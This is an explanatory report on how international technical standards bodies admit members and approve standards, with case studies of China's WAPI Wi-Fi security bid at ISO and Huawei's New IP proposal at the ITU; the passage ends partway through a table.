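# Authoritarian states and security contractors in international AI standard-setting

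## How international technical standards are made and who may take part

A technical standard is a published specification that makers, operators and buyers follow so that their products work together or reach the same level of quality. Standards set the dimensions of a shipping container, the signals a phone exchanges with a mast and the way a passport chip stores a photograph. Committees of engineers write most standards, and governments write few. The committees meet under the rules of a standards body, an organisation whose members agree on technical specifications for others to use. Many of the engineers work for companies with a product to sell.

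A few of these bodies set most of the rules for telecommunications and the internet. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national standards organisations, and the two bodies run a joint committee on information technology. Companies and public agencies join the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) directly. 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards bodies, writes the specifications for mobile networks, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the internet's core protocols. Several of these organisations now also work on standards for artificial intelligence, chiefly ISO and IEC through their joint committee.

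Authoritarian governments, surveillance companies and intelligence agencies send people to the committees that write international technical standards, and the rules usually allow it. What they can gain depends on who may join, who votes, and how far a finished standard constrains people who did not help write it.

### Why a voluntary standard can bind

Unlike technical regulations, which are law, ISO's standards are not mandatory, as the International Trade Centre's *International standards* points out. The pressure to follow them often comes from customers. A ministry that wants cameras or a phone network typically cites standards to describe what it needs, and a supplier that does not meet them loses the contract. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement reinforces this practice by requiring public buyers in the states that signed it to base their specifications on international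 standards, where these exist and where appropriate.

Laws also cite standards. The European Commission can ask ETSI for standards that support EU legislation, and a company that follows such a standard can normally presume that it has met the matching legal requirement. Once ETSI publishes a European Standard, its directives (2026) require national standards organisations to withdraw any conflicting national standard. The International Telecommunication Regulations, a global treaty, refer to ITU standards, as ITU's *Resolution 1* (2022) records.

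Patents also give companies a commercial motive to shape standards. If a standard requires a technique that one company has patented, everyone who builds to the standard needs a licence from that company. Standards bodies generally ask the owner to promise licences on fair and reasonable terms, which limits the price but still lets the owner earn income from the patent. The owner also starts with a product that already fits the standard, while its rivals have to redesign theirs.

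International standards get their widest legal reach from the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. Article 2.4 obliges members to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate objective. The WTO's *Technical barriers to trade*, an official summary, describes the agreement less firmly, as strongly encouraging members to base their measures on international standards. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that serves one of the listed objectives and follows an international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a complainant has to rebut that presumption.

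In 2002, Peru used a voluntary international standard to win a case against the European Communities before the WTO's Appellate Body. European law reserved the name "sardines" for a single species. The standard, from the UN's food standards body, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, allowed other species, including one Peru wanted to sell, to carry the name with a qualifier.

The preamble in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* preserves each country's freedom to protect its essential security. The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count as international. Instead, a WTO committee has set six principles for judging this, which ISO/IEC (2026) reproduce at the start of their joint rulebook: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. The Appellate Body applied the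 openness principle in 2012, when it refused to treat the scheme behind a "dolphin-safe" tuna label as an international standard because new states could join only by invitation. A standards body that shut out authoritarian states would therefore risk its standards losing their force in trade law.

Du's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* reproduces and discusses Article 4, which requires governments to ensure that their central government standards bodies follow a code of good practice, and to take reasonable steps to see that other domestic standards bodies follow it too.

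### One proposal's path through the ITU

A company that wants the ITU to standardise its method for identifying devices on a network must first join. It can become a sector member, which lets it take part in the technical work but does not give it the vote that a state has. The company fills in a form, which the ITU passes to the government of the country where the company is based. The ITU sends an invoice only after that government approves, according to ITU's *Your Gateway to Shaping the Future of Global Radio Spectrum Management*, a guide to joining the radio sector. A government can therefore admit its own companies or keep them out.

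A company pays 31,800 Swiss francs a year for membership of the ITU's standardization sector, according to ITU fee lists. An associate pays 10,600 francs and may work in one study group, a committee that drafts standards. Universities pay 3,975 francs. Under the ITU's *Terms & Conditions*, new members from the poorest countries pay an eighth of the full company rate.

Every four years, an assembly of ITU members decides which study groups exist and assigns each a set of work areas, called "Questions". The company looks for a Question that fits its method and submits a written proposal, called a contribution. If the study group takes up the work, a smaller group led by a rapporteur turns the proposal into a draft, which further contributions amend over several meetings. The ITU calls the finished standard a Recommendation.

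The draft then takes one of two routes to approval. The faster route, the alternative approval process, is for Recommendations without policy or regulatory implications, as ITU (2023) reminded members in a circular. It runs as follows:

1. The study group gives its "consent". Under the governing text, Recommendation A.8, this means that the ITU meeting considers the draft sufficiently mature.
2. The director of the ITU's standardization bureau announces the draft to member states and sector members.
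3. A "last call" opens, normally for four weeks according to the ITU guide to the process. Member states and sector members may comment. Associates may comment too, as ITU's *Alternative Approval Process (AAP)* notes.
4. If nobody raises a point of substance, the Recommendation stands approved and the ITU publishes it.
5. If somebody does, the drafters try to settle the comment, and the text goes out for a further review or back to a study group meeting. At that meeting a single objecting state cannot stop it, but two can.

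The slower route, the traditional approval process, gives governments more control. The study group "determines" that a draft is ready, and the ITU consults member states. At least 70% of those that reply must agree to let the study group decide, and the draft then passes only if no member state opposes it at the meeting where the decision is made. An ITU list of drafts on this route in 2025 includes guidelines on the misuse of telephone numbers and on economic and policy aspects of the internet of things.

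A proposer therefore benefits considerably if its text is classed as purely technical. On the fast route, silence counts as approval, and a government that does not read the announcements can miss its chance to object within a month. Sector members also benefit. In an undated brochure, the ITU offers them "final approval on all standards" together with governments, which is a fair description of the fast route. In a formal assembly vote, only member states take part, with one vote each.

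Outsiders can download finished Recommendations for free. Contributions and meeting reports are mostly available only to members, so journalists and rights groups can usually find out what a study group decided but not who proposed what.

### How the other bodies differ

Companies have no vote at ISO or IEC. Each country acts through a national body, such as the British Standards Institution or the Standardization Administration of China, and a company has to persuade its own national body first. A single rulebook has governed both organisations and their joint committee since 5 October 2026, on the timetable Rossi (2026) announced to members in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*.

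Under ISO/IEC rules, a national body chooses for each committee whether to be a participating member with a duty to vote, an observer, or neither. A new project needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least four or five of those supporters, depending on the committee's size, must supply experts. The experts draft the standard in a working group, formally in a personal capacity. The committee then has at least eight weeks to comment on the draft, and its chair decides whether there is consensus. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. Objectors have the right to be heard and to appeal, but they have no veto, and the committee's leadership judges whether their opposition is important enough to count.

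All national bodies may then vote, first in a twelve-week enquiry and usually again in a six-week final ballot. A draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If forty national bodies vote, eleven votes against will defeat the draft. A vote against counts only if it comes with technical comments, which makes it harder for a national body to oppose a standard because of its purpose.

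ETSI gives companies their own votes, and larger companies get more. According to ETSI's *Contribution classes*, a small firm pays €6,300 a year and has three votes, while a company with more than €8 billion in relevant turnover pays €162,450 and has 29. Organisations established in Europe can be full members, and others can be associate members, who also vote on most matters. A foreign group may apply for full membership through a European subsidiary. Members admit applicants by consensus in an online poll held four times a year. If any member objects, the application goes to the general assembly.

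ETSI's members first try to reach consensus. If they can't reach it, a proposal needs 71% of the weighted votes cast. For formal European Standards, each country has a weighted vote instead. Since an EU reform, only national standardisation bodies vote on the standards that the European Commission requests.

Organisations join 3GPP through one of seven regional partners: ETSI, two Japanese bodies, and one each from China, India, South Korea and the United States. If consensus fails, the voting threshold is again 71%, but each member has one vote whatever its size. Because a large corporate group can enrol many subsidiaries, 3GPP caps each group at sixteen votes in any ballot, and at eight through any one regional partner (3GPP, 2025).

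A company normally gains the right to vote at the second face-to-face 3GPP meeting it attends and loses it after missing three in a row. This favours companies that can afford to send delegates to meetings all year. ETSI's fees for 3GPP meetings range from €900 for up to three attendances to €221,700 for more than 900 attendances.

Under 3GPP rules, if a country or region has its own regulatory requirement, the specifications must include it as an option, and the technical groups should not debate whether to accept it. A government can therefore get a function into a worldwide specification by first making it a legal requirement at home.

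The IETF has no formal membership, and people take part as individuals, regardless of who employs them. Working groups proceed by "rough consensus", which the chair judges. The tutorial *Why standards exist, and who writes them* cites the IETF's own procedures to explain that a bare majority is not enough. A steering group of senior engineers then reviews the text before publication. Nearly all of this happens on open mailing lists, so a participant can follow a draft from start to finish without travelling.

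| Body | Who may join | Cost | Who votes | What approval takes | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU standardization sector | States; companies, associations and universities with their government's approval | CHF 31,800 a year for a company; CHF 10,600 as associate; CHF 3,975 for a university | States, one vote each; sector members share in fast-track approval | Fast route: no unresolved comment, or at most one state opposed at a meeting. Slow route: no state opposed | Finished standards, free; few working papers |
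| ISO/IEC | One national body per country; non-profit organisations as liaisons without a vote | National bodies pay dues; each sets its own terms for companies | National bodies, one vote per country | Two-thirds of participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Finished standards, mostly for sale; some drafts through national bodies |
| ETSI | Companies, public bodies, universities and associations | €2,100 to €162,450 a year | Members, with 3 to 29 votes each; countries on European Standards | Consensus, otherwise 71% of weighted votes | Finished standards, free; some drafts |
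| 3GPP | Members of a regional partner | The partner's fee; through ETSI, €3,550 extra for the smallest classes, plus meeting fees | Members that attend regularly, one vote each, within group caps | Consensus, otherwise 71% of votes cast | Specifications and most meeting papers, free |
| IETF | Anyone, as an individual | No membership fee; a charge for meetings | Nobody in working groups | Rough consensus, then steering group approval | Drafts, mailing lists and finished standards, free |

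### Choosing the forum

The remits of these bodies overlap, so a proposer can often choose between them. Forum shopping means taking a proposal to the body whose rules or membership make success most likely. The political scientist Marc Busch analysed the practice in trade disputes in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (2007). A government with a complaint may be able to bring it either to the WTO or to a regional tribunal. Busch argued that the government considers both its chance of winning and whether it wants a precedent that will shape later disputes with every WTO member, one that will shape disputes only with its regional partners, or no precedent at all.

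Laurence Helfer, a legal scholar, described in *Regime Shifting* (2004) how a coalition can move a whole subject from one international venue to another to change the rules. He studied intellectual property, where developing countries and campaign groups that disliked the WTO's patent rules took the argument to bodies concerned with biodiversity, public health and human rights. Julia Morse and Robert Keohane described a wider pattern in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), in which dissatisfied states either shift to an existing institution that suits them better or create a new one to compete with the old.

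An invented example shows the difference between forum shopping, regime shifting and creating a competing body. A state-owned company in the country of Arvia has designed an electricity meter that lets the authorities cut off a single household remotely. At the IETF, engineers would criticize the design in detail on a public mailing list. At ISO, it would need the support of two-thirds of the participating members. Arvia's delegates are forum shopping when they instead take the design to an ITU study group, where many friendly governments and few privacy specialists attend, and present it as a purely technical matter. If Arvia's allies then argue that all meter standards belong at the ITU, they are attempting a regime shift, and if they found a World Metering Organization, they are creating a competitor to the existing bodies.

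Busch's theory needs some adjustment to apply to standards, because a tribunal's ruling binds the parties wherever they chose to litigate, while a standard has to attract users. Manufacturers who took no part in writing Arvia's specification may ignore it, and an easy forum can produce a standard that nobody implements. Choosing an easy forum works best where the buyer is a government, or where regulators adopt ITU texts because they lack the staff to write their own.

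Motive is also hard to establish from outside. Arvia might have gone to the ITU because utilities in its region already work there. Stronger evidence of forum shopping would be an earlier rejection of the same text by another body, or documents showing that the proposer considered who would vote. States with different politics have used the tactic. The United States and its allies moved intellectual property into the trade system, and developing countries later tried to move it out.

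### Authoritarian states and security contractors

This report calls a state authoritarian if published democracy indices class it as non-democratic. All the main indices class China, Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia this way, but they disagree about some other countries. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, classed India as an "electoral autocracy" in its 2025 report, while the Economist Intelligence Unit's 2024 index classed it as a "flawed democracy". The two weigh elections, press freedom and the courts differently, and governments that score badly dispute the method. Any argument that depends on the label should therefore name the index it uses.

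It is hard to tell when a company speaks for its state. A private manufacturer from an authoritarian country may be following orders, anticipating them, or trying to sell equipment, and committee records seldom show which. Calling a state authoritarian does not presume misconduct in standards work, since intelligence agencies of democracies have also tried to manipulate standards.

A security contractor is a company that sells surveillance, interception or other security technology to governments. A firm that sells only phone-tapping equipment plainly qualifies, but large makers of network equipment are harder to classify. Many countries require operators to provide lawful interception, meaning access to communications under a legal order, and the operators' suppliers build it in. Counting every such supplier would include most of the telecommunications industry, while counting only specialists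 would exclude some of the biggest sellers, for whom police and intelligence customers are a small share of revenue. Cloud providers and developers of general-purpose AI that sell to defence ministries are also hard to classify, and many of these companies would reject the name. The workable test is whether the standard at issue covers security technology that the company sells to governments.

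## China's Wi-Fi security standard at ISO, 2003–2006

In 2003 the Chinese government ordered that all Wi-Fi equipment sold in China use a Chinese security method, the WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure (WAPI). It suspended the order in spring 2004 under American pressure, then asked ISO and IEC to make WAPI an international standard. National bodies voted it down in March 2006. China accused its American rivals of conspiring against WAPI. Those rivals kept minutes of their campaign, so outsiders can check some of the accusations.

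### The order and its suspension

Wi-Fi devices follow the 802.11 standards of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body based in the United States. Their first security scheme, WEP, was weak. All users of a network shared one short key, and attackers could easily break it. *WAPI* (Gao 2008), a history based partly on interviews with Chinese officials and companies, describes how this weakness gave China a reason to develop an alternative. IEEE was working on its own replacement, 802.11i, but did not approve it until June 2004.

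China's Ministry of Information Industry set up a standards group in 2001 whose members included Huawei, Lenovo and the computer maker Founder. In the group's design, called WAPI, a laptop and a wireless access point identify themselves with digital certificates, which a central server checks. The two devices then agree on keys and encrypt their traffic with a block cipher, an algorithm that scrambles data in fixed-size blocks. China published WAPI as a national standard in May 2003 but kept the cipher secret.

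In November 2003 two Chinese agencies banned the production, import and sale of Wi-Fi equipment without WAPI from 1 December. The government gave the WAPI cipher only to eleven Chinese companies. A foreign manufacturer needed an agreement with one of them to make its products, and many of them were its competitors. The companies did not have to offer a licence and could charge any price for one. Foreign chipmakers also feared that they would have to reveal their designs.

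The agencies soon extended the deadline to 1 June 2004. Broadcom, the largest maker of Wi-Fi chips, said it might stay out of the Chinese market, and Intel announced it had no plans to sell WAPI chips. According to Gao, a ministry official confirmed that the Chinese side had asked Intel for higher royalties than the company would accept.

In March 2004 the US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative wrote to two Chinese vice premiers, calling the order a dangerous precedent for using standards as trade barriers. In a settlement on 21 April, China agreed to suspend the order indefinitely, to revise WAPI in response to comments from Chinese and foreign firms, and to take part in international standards work on wireless encryption. In return, the United States promised to ease some controls on high-technology exports and to support China's bid for "market economy status"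 at the WTO.

China also had a practical reason to settle. By April only Founder had certified WAPI products, and ministry officials told Gao that Founder's access points did not work with existing Wi-Fi and cost too much to make. If the ban had taken effect in June, Chinese buyers would have had almost no certified wireless products to buy.

### The move to ISO

China submitted WAPI to ISO and IEC in July 2004. It had just promised to work through international bodies, so the move was partly what Washington had asked for. An ISO standard could also have helped China revive its order requiring WAPI, because WTO rules favour regulations that follow international standards. Ellinger, a member of an American wireless industry group, raised this possibility in a set of slides titled *Ethernet*. No Chinese document cited in the dispute states such a plan.

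ISO routinely adopted IEEE's Wi-Fi standards. An unnamed member of IEEE's Wi-Fi group said that nobody had previously brought in a rival proposal from outside the group (quoted in Lawson, 2006, *ISO rejects China's WAPI wireless security protocol*). The first meeting to consider both WAPI and 802.11i took place in Orlando, Florida, in November 2004. The United States refused visas to three of the five Chinese delegates, all of them wireless experts. China's standards administration accused the US government of conspiring with IEEE. The meeting agreed to hold a special session on the two proposals.

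That session, in Sulzbach near Frankfurt in February 2005, ended in the first Chinese walkout. Gao writes that the organisers took WAPI off the agenda on procedural grounds. *China walks out of wireless LAN security talks* (Mannion, 2005) gives a fuller account from unnamed sources. China's original submission was on the fast track, which sends an existing standard straight to a ballot of national bodies. Someone had withdrawn that submission and replaced it with a revised text that was not on the fast track, while 802.11i stayed on it. The Chinese delegates disputed who had the authority to request a withdrawal, and when.

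China won most of this argument. In May 2005 ISO agreed to evaluate the two proposals side by side. Engineers from both camps met in Beijing in August but failed to merge the proposals. The Chinese group later complained that IEEE had been condescending. In October both proposals went to the fast-track ballot.

### The votes

The ballots ran from 7 October 2005 to 7 March 2006. Under the rules printed in the WAPI draft (ISO/IEC, 2005), approval required 75% of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, and the support of two-thirds of the participating members that voted. National bodies could vote for both proposals, but IEEE told them this would be a problem because the two texts made contradictory changes to the same base standard.

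Godfrey (2006), in *Approved Minutes of the IEEE P802.11 Full Working Group*, recorded the official totals:

| Proposal | Yes | No | Abstain | Yes, as a share of votes cast | Yes votes needed for 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 802.11i | 24 | 3 | 4 | 89% | 21 of 27 |
| WAPI | 8 | 17 | 5 | 32% | 19 of 25 |

Press reports gave different figures for the vote. China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* reported that eight of ISO's 25 members supported WAPI. Eight is correct, but 25 is the number of national bodies that voted yes or no on WAPI, not ISO's total membership. The Chinese standards group also counted eight yes votes for WAPI and 24 for 802.11i, in a protest that CERNET published in *China strongly against 802.11i for spreading misinformation* (2006).

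An InformationWeek article, based on documents leaked to the trade paper EE Times, reported that 22% of ISO's members backed WAPI and 86% backed 802.11i. The official totals do not produce those percentages. With abstentions counted, they give 27% and 77%. The leaked figures may cover only the participating members, whose votes had to pass a separate test, but the article gives no vote counts to confirm this. WAPI lost heavily on either set of figures. To reach 75%, China would have needed eleven of the seventeen opponents to vote in favor instead.

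### The objection to a secret cipher

Cryptographers generally trust a cipher only after outsiders have tried and failed to break it. If the method is secret, a buyer cannot tell whether the cipher is weak or has a deliberate back door. The IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *Proposed general comments for NB's on ISO/IEC JTC1 Fast Track ballot* (2006) raised this objection with national bodies and also objected that the WAPI text did not require any particular cipher. The text left the choice to national regulation and named an undisclosed cipher, SMS4, for use in China. Two manufacturers could therefore both comply with the standard and still produce devices that could not communicate with each other.

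The Chinese government had classified the cipher, and an international committee could not assess the system's security without seeing it. National bodies at ISO later refused ciphers from the US National Security Agency too, so China was not the only government whose ciphers they distrusted.

According to Ellinger, China declassified SMS4, a cipher with 128-bit blocks and a 128-bit key, in January 2006, about two months before voting ended. IEEE's description of the cipher as undisclosed was therefore becoming out of date while its documents circulated. But Ellinger maintained that the details then available were not enough to operate the cipher, and some voters still complained in March that China had not disclosed its algorithms. Even a complete specification would have given cryptographers only weeks to study it.

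Ellinger also listed interception and user identification among China's "apparent goals" but gave no evidence. The secrecy meant that outsiders could not rule out a back door, but it did not show that one existed.

Some of IEEE's other objections were strong. WAPI would have deleted WEP from the standard, so more than 200 million existing devices would no longer have complied. China answered that keeping WEP would compromise security. IEEE replied that the standard already allowed networks with no security, and that any country could forbid WEP on its territory. The fast track was meant for mature standards, yet China had made substantial changes to WAPI as late as August 2005. IEEE 802, the committee that oversees the Wi-Fi group, pointed out that, by its own wording, the draft was only based on China's national standard, whereas the rules called for an existing one (IEEE 802, 2005). China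 replied that the changes were minor.

### The complaints against IEEE and Intel

China's standards administration appealed to ISO in April and May 2006, accusing IEEE of "unethical activities", including a conspiracy against WAPI, insults to China, intimidation and threats. According to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*, which relied on the state-run People's Daily Online, the Chinese standards group said it had 49 pieces of evidence that IEEE had misled voters. The group blamed Intel for dominating the process. InformationWeek also reported that ISO had agreed to investigate.

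IEEE's own records confirm that it ran an organised campaign in which Intel had a leading part. Jesse Walker of Intel chaired the small group that handled the ballots. Another Intel employee was its secretary in November 2005, when the group went through a list of ISO's members. *IEEE 802.11 Ad Hoc on JTC1/SC6 Meeting Minutes* (Sood and Eastlake, 2005) records the aim: "We need to get enough members to block". In a straw poll on whether to call the Chinese cipher "undisclosed" or "secret", the group chose the milder "undisclosed" by eleven votes to three. Chinese experts were then mainly criticising WEP and TKIP, an interim upgrade for older devices that 802.11i retained, and the minutes record a need to "re-direct that argument".

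In January 2006 the group planned who would lobby each national body. Turner, who worked at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory, noted with satisfaction in *JTC1 SC6 Ad Hoc Meeting Interim Minutes January 2006* (2006) that many national bodies had borrowed IEEE's text in an earlier round of comments. Some had objected to the text's aggressive tone. The group then approved a form with ready-made reasons for a "no" vote and a blank for the country's name. The voters' published reasons are weaker evidence than they appear, because an unknown number came from IEEE, WAPI's main opponent.

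China also lobbied. According to Turner, it sent national bodies a rebuttal of about 110 pages and invited representatives to Beijing, but not those of the United States. IEEE had no vote at ISO, and organisations without one normally influenced the result by persuading national bodies. The minutes show hard lobbying but no threats or tampering with the count.

Most of IEEE's main claims hold up, but one of its figures looks doubtful. IEEE told national bodies that non-Chinese companies had tried for two years to buy a WAPI device and failed, which fits the shortage of products that Gao describes. In the IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *Fast Track Executive Summary Letter* (2006), it also claimed that more than 200 million devices capable of using 802.11i were in use, and that new Wi-Fi devices were appearing at just over 275,000 a day, up from about 50,000 before IEEE approved the standard.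 Even at the higher rate throughout, the nineteen months since approval would have added only about 160 million devices. The 200 million must therefore include older devices, yet in its ready-made comments IEEE told the same voters that many older devices could not be upgraded to advanced security. The letter exaggerated how far 802.11i had spread, though Wi-Fi itself was plainly far more common than WAPI.

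The most sympathetic part of China's complaint concerns the visa refusals, which kept Chinese experts out of a meeting about their own proposal. Only the host government could have prevented that, and the published accounts contain no evidence connecting IEEE with the decision. The later ballot also gave China five months to make its case in writing to every voter.

National bodies met in Prague in June 2006 to review the ballots. Only they could attend, so IEEE's group looked for Wi-Fi experts to place on national delegations, some of which had asked for help, according to *JTC1 SC6 Ad Hoc Meeting Plenary Minutes March 2006* (Turner, 2006). The minutes also record that a national body could change a "no" to a "yes" in Prague but not the reverse. The meeting was therefore China's last chance to win over opponents. China's delegation walked out for the second time, accusing IEEE of manipulating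 the vote. IEEE said its offer to merge parts of WAPI into 802.11i was still open.

Despite the appeals, ISO had ratified 802.11i by July, according to minutes of the IEEE 802.11 Working Group (2006), and ISO/IEC (2006) published it on 13 December. This weakened China's position under trade law, because any new order to use WAPI would now have departed from an international standard. China would have had to argue that 802.11i was ineffective or inappropriate for its needs.

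### WAPI after the defeat

In December 2005 three Chinese ministries and agencies had already told public bodies to give priority to Chinese wireless technology in their purchasing. China had not joined the WTO's procurement agreement, so it could favour domestic products in government purchasing in a way it could not in the open market. In March 2006, as the ballots closed, 22 Chinese companies formed an alliance to promote WAPI. They included the four big telecom operators and IWNCOMM, which had developed the underlying technology. China also said it would license foreign firms directly, dropping the rule that had caused much of the opposition. One American chipmaker, Conexant, applied to join the alliance, according to the blog post *A New WAPI*.

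In 2008 China tried again at ISO, this time asking for WAPI as a separate standard alongside Wi-Fi's existing security. *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008), by the China National Body, claimed fast-growing adoption at home, use at the Beijing Olympics and strong commitments from all major Chinese operators. The paper was advocacy and gave no sales figures. It also said China would not adopt 802.11i as a national standard, and warned that obstructing WAPI would "hurt again the feeling of China".

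China kept working in the same ISO committee and offered further replacements for IEEE security standards in 2010 and 2011, according to a presentation by IEEE 802. A letter from the chair of IEEE's Wi-Fi group shows that the group was still answering the Chinese national body's comments on ISO's edition of the Wi-Fi standard in August 2022 (Stanley, 2022).

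## The New IP proposal and the dispute over the ITU's role

Unlike ISO, the ITU is run by governments, some of which have long wanted it to write rules for the internet. Members split over this at a 2012 treaty conference in Dubai. In 2019 Huawei and other Chinese organisations asked the ITU to design "New IP", a replacement for the internet's core protocol. ITU study groups refused in December 2020, but parts of the proposal reappeared under other names.

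### The Dubai conference of 2012

The International Telecommunication Regulations are a treaty on how network operators carry international traffic and charge each other for it. ITU members agreed on the text in 1988, when most of that traffic was telephone calls, and met in Dubai in December 2012 to revise it. Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and a few other states circulated a draft that would have given governments equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses, but withdrew it after it leaked.

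The final text was much milder. It committed states to cooperate on network security and to act against unsolicited bulk messages, and it excluded the content of communications. A separate, non-binding resolution encouraged the ITU to take part in the internet's development. The United States and its allies objected that governments could cite the article on bulk messages to justify inspecting traffic, and that any mention of the internet would lead to more ITU rules. Near the end of the negotiations, Iran called for a vote on a sentence in the preamble about states' access to telecommunication services. It passed 77 to 33, and the American delegation announced it would not sign the treaty.

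In Dubai, 89 of the 144 states entitled to sign did so. Russia, China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and most African and Arab states signed, while the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, India, Kenya and nearly all of Europe did not. The split did not simply follow the type of government, since Brazil and South Korea, both democracies in the Economist Intelligence Unit's index for 2012, also signed. Many developing countries were losing international call revenue to internet services, and they had more say at the ITU than in the engineers' bodies that wrote internet standards.

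States that ratified the 2012 text apply it among themselves, while the others still follow the 1988 version. Some governments have since asked for another conference to settle the matter.

### What Huawei proposed

In 2018 the ITU's Study Group 13, which works on future networks, set up a focus group, a temporary and less formal committee, to consider what networks would need to do by 2030. Huawei's staff led the work, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The focus group spent two years on uses such as holographic calls and remote surgery. In January 2020 Huawei presented New IP to the focus group as a way to meet the 2030 requirements. The study group's chair said that New IP was not a product of the focus group, though it might supply solutions for some of the uses the group had considered.

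In September 2019 Huawei, the operators China Mobile and China Unicom, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology submitted the formal proposal to the advisory group that oversees the ITU's standards work. ETNO, the association of European telecom operators, lists these four backers in its position paper. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that supports the IETF, instead of the ministry names a Chinese research academy that belongs to it. The Chinese state was among the sponsors on either account.

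The contribution's backers wanted the next ITU assembly to make the organisation responsible for a "top-down design for the future network". The contribution did not contain a protocol that engineers could build, but Huawei explained the technical ideas in a tutorial at the same meeting.

The Internet Protocol (IP), which New IP would have replaced, governs how data crosses networks. A computer splits a message into packets and gives each one a header containing the sender's and recipient's addresses. These addresses have a fixed length, 32 bits in the older version of the protocol and 128 bits in the newer one. Routers read the destination and pass the packet on without guaranteeing when or whether it will arrive, which engineers call "best effort" delivery. If a packet goes missing, software on the computers at either end usually handles the loss.

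Huawei proposed to change each of these features:

- **Variable-length addresses.** A small sensor could use a short address and a large network a long one. An address could also identify a service, a piece of content, a device or a person, whereas an IP address mainly shows where a device is attached to the network.
- **Built-in authentication.** The network would check that packets came from their stated source. Huawei wanted to stop attackers from forging addresses or flooding a target with traffic. Internet users today mostly rely on separate security protocols, which individual networks and applications may or may not use.
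- **Guaranteed delivery.** A packet could carry a "contract", an instruction in its header that states, for example, the longest acceptable delay. Routers along the path would have to meet it. A remote-controlled crane could then receive its commands on time even when the network was busy.

Huawei also wanted to connect "ManyNets", its name for satellite, factory and other networks that use different technologies. It argued that these might otherwise become isolated from each other. In *An analysis of the "New IP" proposal to the ITU-T*, a discussion paper for the Internet Society, Sharp replied that engineers had built the internet to connect different kinds of network. A demonstration in 1977 had already linked a radio network, a satellite network and a wired one.

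### The replies from engineers and operators

The Financial Times brought the proposal to wide attention on 27 March 2020, reporting that New IP would "bake authoritarianism" into the internet and include a "shut up command" to cut off communications. The IETF sent the ITU its reply three days later. CERNET, China's education and research network, published the full text with a Chinese translation.

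The IETF saw no evidence that anyone needed a single new system "designed from the top down", and it called several of the proposal's claims unsupported or wrong. Huawei and its partners had written that today's network was designed for only two kinds of devices, telephones and computers, yet billions of sensors and other connected objects already used it. They had treated satellite links as a new challenge, although the IETF had published guidance on them in 1999. They had also warned that separate networks would need complex "translators" between them, but the IETF pointed out that networks with different kinds of address would need them too.

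The claims about speed conflicted with a physical limit. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond in a vacuum, and only about 200 kilometres in optical fibre, so no protocol can deliver a surgeon's command from one continent to another within a millisecond. The ITU's own Study Group 12 explained this to the advisory group in September 2020, according to the Internet Society.

The RIPE NCC, which distributes internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia, also objected. In the post *Do We Need a New IP?*, Hogewoning, a member of its policy staff, questioned the claim that 128-bit addresses would run out. That length allows about 3.4 × 10^38 addresses, more than 10^28 for every person alive, and New IP would have started from 128 bits too. But Hogewoning considered the beliefs behind New IP more dangerous than the technology. Staff of Huawei and its research arm Futurewei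 had said several times that they saw New IP as an opportunity to replace the internet's open decision-making with a top-down structure.

Sharp drew on earlier attempts to add similar features to the internet, which showed that a standardised feature does not become part of the network until operators decide to pay for it. In the 1990s the IETF standardised a way for applications to reserve network capacity. Some private networks used it, but operators never offered it across the whole internet, because coordinating and billing between thousands of independent companies cost too much. The first specification of IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, included encryption, but most consumer networks did not use it.

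European operators had the same concern about cost. The Internet Society reports that their association, ETNO, told Study Group 13 that operators might have to replace equipment before they had recovered their investment. ETNO agreed with Huawei that current networks could hardly meet the needs of some virtual-reality services, but it wanted the bodies already responsible for internet protocols to make the improvements.

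All these critics had something to lose from New IP: the IETF its control of the core protocol, the RIPE NCC its role in distributing addresses, and the operators their investments. The Internet Governance Project, which had no such stake, agreed that New IP was too vague to be a standard but took one of Huawei's complaints seriously, arguing that the existing bodies could make only gradual changes and had no way to consider a radical redesign. Even so, Huawei never published a design detailed enough to answer the most serious technical objection, which concerned compatibility.

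### Renaming, refusal and reuse

In July 2020 Huawei brought the proposal to Study Groups 11 and 13 under a new name, "Future Vertical Communication Networks". A "vertical" network serves one industry, such as manufacturing. The Internet Society said the substance had not changed. The Internet Governance Project thought Huawei was retreating from replacing the whole internet, and noted that Richard Li, who helped lead the work, now spoke of an "industrial internet". ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, could not tell whether Huawei had narrowed its aim.

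After several member states objected, the study groups decided in December 2020 not to accept the proposed work, and to stop discussing New IP until at least the ITU's next standards assembly, in March 2022. In *Huawei Wants the ITU to Adopt a New Internet Communication Protocol*, the trade journalist Toulas named Britain, Sweden and the United States as opponents, and reported only a rumour that Russia and Saudi Arabia would support Huawei. The ITU's secretary-general throughout the dispute was a Chinese engineer, Houlin Zhao, but the secretary-general cannot overrule a study group's members on what work it takes up.

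The refusal applied to the name and the overall plan. It did not prevent anyone from proposing a single feature as a separate project. The Internet Society and the DNS Research Federation's *Standards*, a paper written for policymakers who follow these committees, list proposals that resemble parts of New IP:

| Date | Where | Proposal | Closest part of New IP |
|---|---|---|---|
| From July 2020 | IETF | Flexible IP address structure | Variable-length addresses |
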